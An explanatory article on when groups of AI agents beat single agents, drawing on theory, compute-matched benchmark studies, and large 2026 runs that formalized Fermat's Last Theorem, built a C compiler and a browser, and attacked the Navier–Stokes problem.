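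### What theory proves about communication

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model of a group of agents to prove which kinds of task gain from being divided. They split an input of length $N$ equally among $w$ agents, each a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. At each step an agent can write a token for its own use or send one to the others. They count the total number of steps by all agents, the number of messages, and the longest chain of steps in which each waits for the one before, which represents wall-clock time.

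They prove that one agent can replace any such group by taking each agent's turn, as in the simulation described earlier, and that this increases the total number of steps by at most a constant factor. In this model, dividing a problem among agents can therefore save time but not much compute.

Saving time also requires communication. If a group can solve a task with a fixed number of messages, however long the input, then one agent can solve it in a fixed number of steps, so extra agents can save little time. The table shows how the resources needed grow for three kinds of task, ignoring constant factors.

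| Task | Time with $w$ agents | Messages | Benefit of division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact in a long text | Constant | Constant | Longer inputs |
| Track a state through $N$ changes | $N/w + \log w$ | $w$ | Longer inputs and less time |
| Follow a chain of $k$ facts | $k$ | $k$ | Longer inputs only |

Tasks that involve tracking a state benefit most from being divided among agents. Suppose agents must decide whether the string 11100100 contains an odd or even number of ones. Four agents take two digits each and report even, odd, odd and even. Two agents combine these reports in pairs and get odd and odd, and one agent combines those to get even. With a million digits and a thousand agents, each agent reads a thousand digits, and then the agents combine their reports in about ten rounds. The group therefore needs roughly a thousand sequential steps, compared with a million for one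 agent.

Agents can't work through a chain of facts in parallel when each step depends on the previous answer. To find the boss of George's friend, for example, they must first find out who the friend is. If one agent has that fact and another has the list of bosses, the second can't look up the answer until the first has reported. More agents can hold more facts, but in the worst case they still need the same number of steps in sequence.

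In the odd-or-even task, dividing the work takes far fewer agents than voting. If every agent reads the whole string, reasons briefly (for a number of steps proportional to $\log N$), and votes, the number of voters needed grows exponentially in some power of $N$. The group that combines partial results takes about the same time with only $N$ agents.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tried these methods with two Llama models. In texts of 10,000 to 100,000 words, agents that each read one part found a hidden fact almost every time, while agents that each read the whole text and then voted sometimes missed it. Combining partial results also beat voting on the odd-or-even task, especially for long strings. On chains of facts, passing questions between agents generally worked better than voting, but voting sometimes did better on the shortest chains, which had four facts. The researchers suggest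 that the extra rounds gave the group more chances to fail. All of these puzzles have a known way to divide them, but large projects seldom do.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and it ran to 129 pages. A version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, is far longer because it must include every step that a human reader would fill in, along with much of the earlier mathematics that Wiles could cite. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading a community effort to write the Lean version, with funding for five years. A group of Claude agents finished it in 11 days in August 2026.

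Their first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build Prove2Me, adds that the agents duplicated work. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding automatically generated boilerplate.

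The successful run used Prove2Me and began on August 7. A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce a particular elliptic curve, and the proof shows that no such curve can exist. It relies on several large theorems, including results by Barry Mazur, by Kenneth Ribet, and by Wiles and Richard Taylor. The final argument uses only the statements of these theorems, so different agents could work on proving different theorems at the same time. This time the agents could track the project with the dependency graph.

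The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records about 2,100 proved theorems on the second day and more than 10,000 on the sixth. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. The final proof used 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of agents wrote about 6 billion tokens to produce it.

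Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. They also checked each other's estimates of difficulty. On the fourth day, one agent found that a lemma another had estimated would take a few days depended on Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. It then noticed a shortcut that worked for the particular curve in Fermat's theorem, but not for the lemma as stated.

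Without such checks and Lean, a proof of this size would have almost no chance of being correct. The agents could average only about one error per 42,600 theorems to have an even chance of getting all 29,511 right.

The only Lean that humans wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes set priorities. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, one of them Buzzard's. They also followed a published account of Wiles's argument, so mathematicians had already worked out the main division of the problem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard regards the result as a major advance in formalization but says it reveals nothing about mathematics.

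The change from failure to success is good evidence that a group of this kind needs a reliable shared record, but weaker evidence that the project needed a group. DAPLab says a proof this large is too much for any single agent, but the failed attempts also used several agents, so we can't tell from them what one agent could do with the same graph. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would take almost two years to write 6 billion tokens, so the group would have an advantage in speed, which is (a) of the three tests above.

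### The same theorem with a thousand agents

In November 2026, Anthropic repeated the proof with a team of 1,000 agents and a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the team finished in 28.7 hours. It used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the August run, and its proof was a seventh as long. The team did not use Prove2Me this time, and no researcher directed the work.

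One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents had no other instructions on how to organize themselves. Each one worked on its own copy of the code and then asked to merge its changes into a shared main copy, where a grader checked submitted proofs.

The agents coordinated through an ordinary SQL database, a set of shared tables that programs can search and update. They used it to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Such a database can handle many simultaneous changes without corrupting the data, which matters when a thousand agents may be claiming tasks. It served some of the same purposes as the Prove2Me graph, but the agents had to decide for themselves what to record.

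Computer hardware also limited the number of agents. A single shared machine could support only about 100, and more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Anthropic therefore gave each of the thousand agents its own lightweight virtual machine, a simulated computer with a fixed share of real hardware.

The November team also had a large head start. Anthropic gave it Fermat's theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it as statements to prove, along with the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas with proofs from the August run. The August agents had to work out such statements and definitions for themselves, and a poor choice could have set them back days. The milestones also gave the lead a ready-made way to divide the work. The saving in time and tokens therefore combines the effects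 of more agents, a better model and a problem that was already partly divided.

The larger number of agents explains little of the time saved. Eleven days is 264 hours, so the November run was about nine times as fast. It needed a third as many tokens, which accounts for a factor of three. The other factor of three came from the team writing more tokens per hour, about 70 million compared with 23 million in August. The number of agents had grown at least tenfold, so the average agent wrote much less per hour than before. Helpers may have spent time waiting for assignments or for Lean to check their work, and differences in the model and hardware may also have contributed.

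A fairer test would give the same model the same 60 statements and vary only the number of agents. Martin calls the run a "toy experiment", but it shows that a capable model can organize a large team with general tools. *Numina Fuse* (2026) describes a similar change in another system for writing proofs in Lean. During 2026, its developers replaced a fixed sequence of stages with an orchestrator that chooses which work to start, but kept the stored project state, the Lean tools and the proof checking.

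### A C compiler and the bug that stopped sixteen agents

Software also divides into parts, but the parts are harder to isolate than lemmas because a change in one can break another. Early in 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the kernel of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

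Carlini used no lead agent. Each agent chose a task and claimed it by placing a file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software rejected the later claim, and the agent that made it had to choose another task. After finishing a task, an agent merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and removed its claim. Every session started with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on progress and failed approaches.

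This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different test. Later, each agent tried to get a different small program to compile. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively a single test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than one agent.

Carlini restored the division of labour by changing the test. He compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the new compiler had compiled at least one of its files incorrectly, and an agent could narrow the search by recompiling some of those files with GCC. Because different agents worked on different files, they found different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents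 also needed a way to find such pairs.

The better test made the 16 agents useful again without any change in their number or model. In Amdahl's terms, it turned an indivisible job into a divisible one. But the test depended on GCC, an existing compiler, and a project that is the first of its kind has no finished version to take parts from.

Some of the agents had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation. But neither these specialists nor extra sessions overcame the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Near the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked before. The compiler still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, still had bugs. The code it produced ran more slowly than the code GCC produces with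 all its optimizations turned off. With the earlier Opus 4.5, Carlini had obtained a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, so the better model probably made it possible to compile Linux.

### A web browser and the trouble with equal agents

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had a larger group of agents work on a web browser. In January 2026, its engineer Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had written more than a million lines of code in close to a week. Cursor's first ways of organizing the agents had not worked.

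Lin began with agents of equal rank that claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two agents took the same task. Agents held the lock too long or did not release it, and some failed while holding it. Twenty agents ended up doing the work of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. If this loss had come only from work that could not be divided, Amdahl's law would put that work at roughly 30% to 50% of the total, most of it created by the method of coordination.

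Cursor then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file at any time, but the system rejected an agent's update if another agent had changed the file in the meantime. This was more reliable, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without real progress.

The arrangement that worked had separate roles. Planners examined the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle began afresh. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but it became a bottleneck much like Meta's merge queue. Cursor dropped it after finding that the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. The browser's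 engineer told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that they had also split the project into separate streams, such as page styling, and run each stream's agents on a different machine.

Planners still did not automatically resume when their tasks were finished, some agents ran far too long, and the system needed regular fresh starts to keep agents from straying from their tasks. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* later described a version with thousands of agents that ran for a week and produced code that mostly worked. Lin wrote that Cursor never meant the browser for outside use and expected it to have flaws. Gloeckle and colleagues note that critics accused the project of leaving much of the hard work to existing open-source software. The million lines of code the agents wrote are therefore an imperfect measure of how much of a browser they built.

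Assigning roles does not always help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents that each had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups had to form their own teams, some had prescribed roles, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. These instructions had little effect, but results varied widely between models. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes merged into the main copy fell steeply as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents shared files.

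Identical agents can also undo a division of labour by making identical choices. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name. The games were poor whichever model and instructions Anthropic used. Their controls were confusing, and they ran too fast or too slow for human players. The agents could tell whether a change had merged, but they had no comparable test of whether the game was good.

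## Tests of one agent against many at equal compute

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025) describes a research tool in which a lead agent splits a question among helpers that search the web at the same time. It reports that a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 helpers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task asked for all board members of the S&P 500's information-technology companies. The group divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent made slow searches one after another and failed.

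The group probably also used far more tokens. *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work* quotes Anthropic's estimates that an ordinary agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. By those estimates, a group uses almost four times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Anthropic concluded that groups work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem.

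This is good evidence that the group was the better research tool, especially for someone who wanted the list of directors the same day. But nobody tested whether the single agent would have finished the list with four times as many tokens, so we can't tell how much of the 90.2% came from having several agents and how much from the bigger budget.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

*PACE* lists six resources that a test can equalise: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and the use of outside tools. Thinking tokens are the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer, and total tokens also include the ones it reads. No test can equalise all six, because a group with the same number of tokens as one agent will usually finish sooner.

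Exact equality isn't necessary, though. A test can show that a group has an advantage only if the single agent had at least as much of the chosen resource, and it can rule out an advantage only if the single agent did at least as well with no more. If a group wins with four times the tokens, the test does neither.

The comparison also depends on how the single agent uses its compute. *PACE* allows it to make several independent attempts and take a vote, because no attempt reads another. The paper reanalyses results from Choi and colleagues (2025), who had five agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Across 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and a vote among the five first answers 74.7%. The debate therefore did better than one attempt, but it used more compute than the vote and scored about three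 points lower.

The extra cost comes from reading. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and after the first round each agent rereads the question and the other agents' latest answers. If the answer makes up a share $r$ of the tokens in one attempt, the debate uses as many tokens as

$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent attempts. For five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, that is 20 attempts, so a fair opponent is a vote among 20 answers. For a thousand agents it is about 500,000 attempts, because each agent has to read 999 answers.

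### Five ways of organizing agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements using the same instructions and tools:

- A single agent does all the work.
- In an independent group, agents work without contact and a final step joins their outputs together.
- In a centralized group, a coordinator assigns the work and checks what comes back.
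- In a decentralized group, agents discuss the task as equals.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator but also lets the other agents talk to each other.

They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Groups in the main experiment had at most four agents. The table gives the average percentage of tasks that each of three of the arrangements completed.

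| Task | One agent | Centralized group | Independent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Software repair | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |

The rise from 35% to 63% on financial analysis is a relative gain of about 81%. These questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at the company's operations. Decentralized groups also beat the single agent by 9% on web research and 6% on office tasks.

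Crafting in Minecraft can't usefully be divided among agents, because each move depends on the one before. All four kinds of group did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. The single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A centralized group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up tokens.

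The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the arrangements at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, with the same limit on total steps. But by the paper's measure of efficiency, the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as the centralized group. Since both succeeded on about 46% of tasks, the group seems to have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the groups' losses are more convincing, because they lost even with more tokens, but the 81% gain is less so, because the single agent never had the group's full budget.

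### What error amplification means

Kim and colleagues also measured how mistakes spread. Independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times as much as a single agent, decentralized groups 7.8 times, hybrid groups 5.1 times and centralized groups 4.4 times. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google Research, Kim and Liu (2026) attribute the difference to the coordinator, which can catch a mistake before it reaches the final result.

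Independent groups failed on 63% of tasks and one agent failed on 53%, so the groups failed about 1.2 times as often. The figure of 17.2 is not a ratio of failure rates but an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work their failures to coordinate caused.

The independent groups also had an unusual handicap because the final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Their poor results therefore don't apply to a group that makes many attempts and uses a proof checker or a test suite to pick the right one.

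### The 45% threshold

To predict when groups help, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all their results. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents in this regression is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The expression is zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below this threshold, extra agents tend to help, and above it they tend to do harm. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time leaves at most ten points to gain, while the cost of coordination stays the same.

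The command-line and office tasks in the table are exceptions. One agent completed only 34% of the command-line tasks, yet the centralized group did worse. A decentralized group did slightly better than one agent on the office tasks, even though one agent completed 63% of them.

The claims became more modest as the study grew. The summary from January 2026 covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, on four benchmarks, and its regression explained 51% of the variation in results. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, added software repair and command-line tasks, bringing the total to 260 combinations. Its regression explained 37% of the variation in data held out from the fit, or 41% with a better measure of each model's ability. The regression still picked the best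 arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, and the threshold predicted correctly for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with a new benchmark. The paper calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

That caution is justified because the 260 combinations come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be alike. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's success rate remained significant by itself, but mostly because tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a group. The 0.040 in the formula is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be far from 45%.

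A smaller experiment used up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralized groups using Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. Across the arrangements, doubling the number of agents roughly tripled the number of turns. Kim and colleagues concluded that each agent has too few tokens to reason well when more than three or four share a fixed budget.

### Debate with equal thinking tokens

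Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of group on questions that require several linked facts, giving the single agent and each group the same total number of thinking tokens. They tested four models with budgets from 100 to 10,000 tokens. In the debate group, two agents split the budget, answered separately and criticised each other's answers, and a final step chose an answer. In the sequential group, a planner divided the question into steps and each agent passed its result to the next. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

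| Thinking tokens | One agent | Debate | Sequential group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 37.6 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 38.9 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 38.6 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning in any arrangement. At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent did better on average, though debate almost matched it. The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent often used fewer tokens than the groups, which makes its lead more convincing.

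Debate did outscore a single agent in some cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% on the harder set of questions, compared with 41.9% for one agent. Part of the gap arose because Gemini tended to stop thinking early when it worked alone. Telling it to consider different readings of the question before answering raised its solo score to 45.5%.

Tran and Kiela also tested the exception in their theory, which is that a group can win when a single agent can't make good use of the text it is given. When they replaced 30% of the tokens in Qwen3-30B's input with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential group was clearly better. The group did not clearly win when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences instead. Splitting the work seems to help most when the text is misleading, and less when it is long or incomplete.

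*PACE* argues that debate adds so little because agents with the same question and documents can't give each other new information. Debate can still help an agent use the information it has, but so can more attempts or longer thinking.

Debate can also talk agents out of right answers. Let $a$ be the chance that a round of debate corrects a wrong agent, and $b$ the chance that it misleads a right one. If a share $p$ of agents is right before the round, that share changes by

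$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the dividing line is 75%. A group that starts at 60% gains six points, and one that starts at 90% loses six. This treats $a$ and $b$ as fixed, although in practice an agent is probably easier to persuade when most of the others agree. Still, it explains how a threshold like Kim's could arise, and why its position would depend on the agents.

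The same paper audits nine published studies. On average, groups scored 3.2 points below a single attempt and 4.2 points below single agents that had several attempts or a matched budget. Groups had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they tied with or lost to repeated attempts. In a new experiment, debate on a multiple-choice exam scored 1.5 points lower than a vote that used the same number of tokens. Another test gave each agent different evidence, so that communication could add information. Debate did worse than random guessing among the four options, so the agents evidently failed to combine the evidence.

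### Small agents against a larger model

Groups of small models have done better against a single large one. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team from Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A planner gave tasks to three helpers that could search the web, run code or read files. They compared the team with a single 32-billion-parameter agent that could use the same tools directly.

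The team and the larger model both scored 23.0% on GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks. The team scored higher on competition mathematics (55% to 45%) and slightly lower on graduate science questions (58.6% to 60.1%) and on questions that link several facts (14% to 15%). The ICLR 2026 abstract for this work said that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single models, but the full paper, which reports these mixed results, says only that they can do so.

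Comparing the team with the same 8-billion-parameter model working alone better shows what the team contributed. With the same tools, the single small agent scored 40% in mathematics, 15 points below the team, and 45.5% on the science questions, 13 points below. It also used about 19,500 tokens per question, while the team used about 11,000. The team therefore scored higher on these tests with fewer tokens, which is more than test (b) requires.

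But the planner also worked from a short summary of progress, while the single agent reread its whole history at every step. A single agent could keep a summary too, but Żywot and colleagues didn't test one that did, so the gain may have come from the summary rather than the number of agents.

The studies also disagree on where a group most needs a strong model. Żywot and colleagues found that helper size hardly mattered once the planner reasoned before acting. GAIA scores were 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% with helpers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues found that strong helpers mattered more than a strong coordinator in web research. In *Gaia2* (2026), replacing Llama 4 Maverick helpers with Claude helpers raised scores whether the coordinator was Llama or Claude.

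### When to enlarge one agent and when to add more

A developer with a fixed budget can let one agent think for longer or run more agents. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out which is better for yes/no questions. They define an agent's edge over guessing as $\mu = 2p-1$, where $p$ is its chance of being right. The edge is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an agent that is always right. When the edge is small, an agent with budget $x$ has an edge of about $kx^{\beta}$, so $\beta$ measures how quickly the edge grows with the budget.

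In a large group, no single agent can read every report. A model that can take in 200,000 tokens has room for only 200 reports of 1,000 tokens each. The agents therefore form a tree, in which each agent above the bottom level takes the majority view of $b$ reports and passes it upwards. Suppose the edge grows by a factor $\alpha$ at each level. With $N$ agents at the bottom there are $\log_b N$ levels, so the edge grows by $N^s$ in total, where $s = \log\alpha/\log b$. If these agents share a budget $B$ equally and messages cost little, the edge at the top is about

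$$k\left(\frac{B}{N}\right)^{\beta} N^{s} = kB^{\beta}N^{\,s-\beta}.$$

Adding agents therefore helps only if $s$ is greater than $\beta$.

The majority of three independent reports has 1.5 times the edge of one report, as long as that edge is small. If messages lose a tenth of the edge, and all three reports are identical 20% of the time because the agents share the same strengths and blind spots, then $\alpha$ is $0.9 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 1.5) = 1.26$, and $s$ is 0.21. Adding agents is then better only if doubling one agent's budget would raise its edge by less than about 16%. If the reports are identical 80% of the time, $\alpha$ falls to 0.99. The edge then shrinks at every level, and a tall enough tree does no better than guessing.

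Liu and colleagues checked these predictions only in simulations built on the same assumptions, so the values for real agents remain unknown. The theory also covers only agents that all judge the same question, so it doesn't apply to a group whose members each prove a different lemma.

### A guessing game that peaked at 16 agents

Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, deliberately gave agents different evidence by showing each one a small piece of a hidden national flag. The agents talked in random pairs before naming the country. Shaw, in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, says the groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents. The share of agents with the right answer rose as groups grew to 16 agents, then fell in larger groups. According to Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, the researchers had expected the share to level off.

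Small groups often lacked a decisive piece of the flag and sometimes unanimously chose the wrong country. Large groups had enough evidence but split into camps. In one run with the French flag, 16 agents agreed on France, while 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has vertical red and white stripes.

The larger groups had bigger total budgets, because the number of conversations grew with the number of agents, so a smaller budget can't explain their decline. The game's memory limit probably contributed, though. Each agent could remember at most eight messages, enough to hear from everyone in a group of eight but only a small part of a group of 64.

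Other arrangements gave different results. When all the agents could see each other's current answers, better instructions on how to weigh those answers raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. Mixed teams of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone, because the two models made different kinds of mistakes. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against using the game to draw conclusions about real groups of agents.

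### Few agents, short tasks and older models

The main objection to these tests is that they differ greatly from the large runs of 2026. Except in the flag game, the groups had fewer than ten agents, the tasks were short, and developers have since released much stronger models. The average task in Kim's experiment took 4,800 reasoning tokens, while Anthropic's 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about 2 billion output tokens, roughly 400,000 times as many. No current model can fit that much text in its context window, so a realistic comparison would be with a single agent that saves its work to files and regularly restarts with a fresh context. None of these studies compared such an agent with a group of hundreds using equal compute.

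The exact numbers are unlikely to last. The peak at 16 agents depends on how the flag game works, and the limit of three or four agents depends on small budgets and frequent messages. The 45% threshold may remain a rough guide, but it will apply to different tasks. As models improve, they score above 45% on old tasks, where groups then help less, and people give them harder tasks, on which they fail more often.

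Stronger models may not be better at working together. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports that OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result in a test where agents lost nothing by helping others, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. In June 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reported that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. Newer models may behave differently, particularly if developers train them to work in groups.

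The findings that don't depend on a particular model should hold up better. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, the total amount of reading will still grow with the square of the group's size, so a group of thousands has to limit who reads what. Agents with the same information will still have nothing new to tell each other. One agent should still do better on tasks in which each step depends on the last, since a better model doesn't make the steps less dependent.

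Several agents should still be faster than one at financial analysis, where the gain was large, because they can read different documents at the same time. It is less certain that a group also does better with equal tokens. Short summaries should become more valuable as tasks get longer, because an agent that rereads its whole history uses more tokens at every step. But a single agent can keep summaries too, so a fair test on long tasks would have to give it the same system of notes as the group.

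## What large groups and single agents did on open problems in mathematics

Most groups in the equal-compute tests had fewer than ten agents. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 on an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids such as air and water. Nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity, or blowup. Real fluids can't do this, so the equations would stop describing the fluid at a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

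### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all those still open and a few other important problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages within their own group.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Versions A and B state that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, while C and D state that it can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so that some agents would be working toward the correct answer either way.

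The agents also received some easier problems, including the blowup question for the Euler equations. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on the question for about 50 hours and proved that blowup can occur even when no outside force acts on the fluid.

This surprised the researchers. They decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave those agents the Euler solution to start from. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and put these into new prompts. The group that eventually found the proof had received such prompts.

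That group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, reached a proof of versions C and D on September 5, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean and checking it. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out as it speeds up. An outside force acts on the fluid, and the hard part was keeping that force smooth while the speed grows without limit. To do this, the agents had to make very large terms in the equations cancel almost exactly.

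People made many of the decisions that orchestration software might otherwise make. They chose the problems, divided the versions among groups, saw that the Euler result mattered, moved the agents and decided when groups should share ideas. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run, so some of the later progress may have come from a better model rather than from the extra agents or the shared ideas.

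The agents also started with part of the strategy. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had found a way to build a blowup from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution by itself. By 2023 they had used it to prove a blowup for a version of the Euler equations. The force on each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. The remaining step was to find layers whose combined force was smooth. This was still a famous open problem, but a much narrower one than the problem posed in 2000.

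Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a related Euler problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, and that OpenAI denied this.

OpenAI reported no solution to any of the other Millennium problems its agents tried. This is weak evidence about the limits of large groups, because the researchers took agents off those problems partway through. But Navier–Stokes is widely discussed because that attempt succeeded, and more than half of the effort's tokens, about 170 billion out of 300 billion, went to other problems.

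### What the numbers amount to

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. The rough calculations below use these totals and assume that the final group of 10,000 did all the work, although other groups may have done some of it.

Each agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent about 270 messages, which is roughly three messages an hour and one for every 48,000 tokens (about 36,000 words). Most messages probably reached only a small part of the group, whereas in the debates of the equal-compute tests every agent read every other agent's answer. If a message had 200 tokens and all 10,000 agents had read all 2.7 million messages, each agent would have read 540 million tokens, about 40 times as much as it wrote.

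Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of one agent's time. This is an upper limit because many agents joined late. The Euler solution took about 50 hours, so agents that moved over afterward had at most 38 hours left. If all 10,000 had started at that point, the total would be 43 years. The token count leads to a similar estimate, since one agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to write 130 billion.

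So the group gained at least speed, which is test (a) of the three set out at the beginning. The Euler run also gained speed, but less. A hundred agents working for 50 hours put in about seven months of one agent's time, and a patient researcher could wait that long for a single agent to finish.

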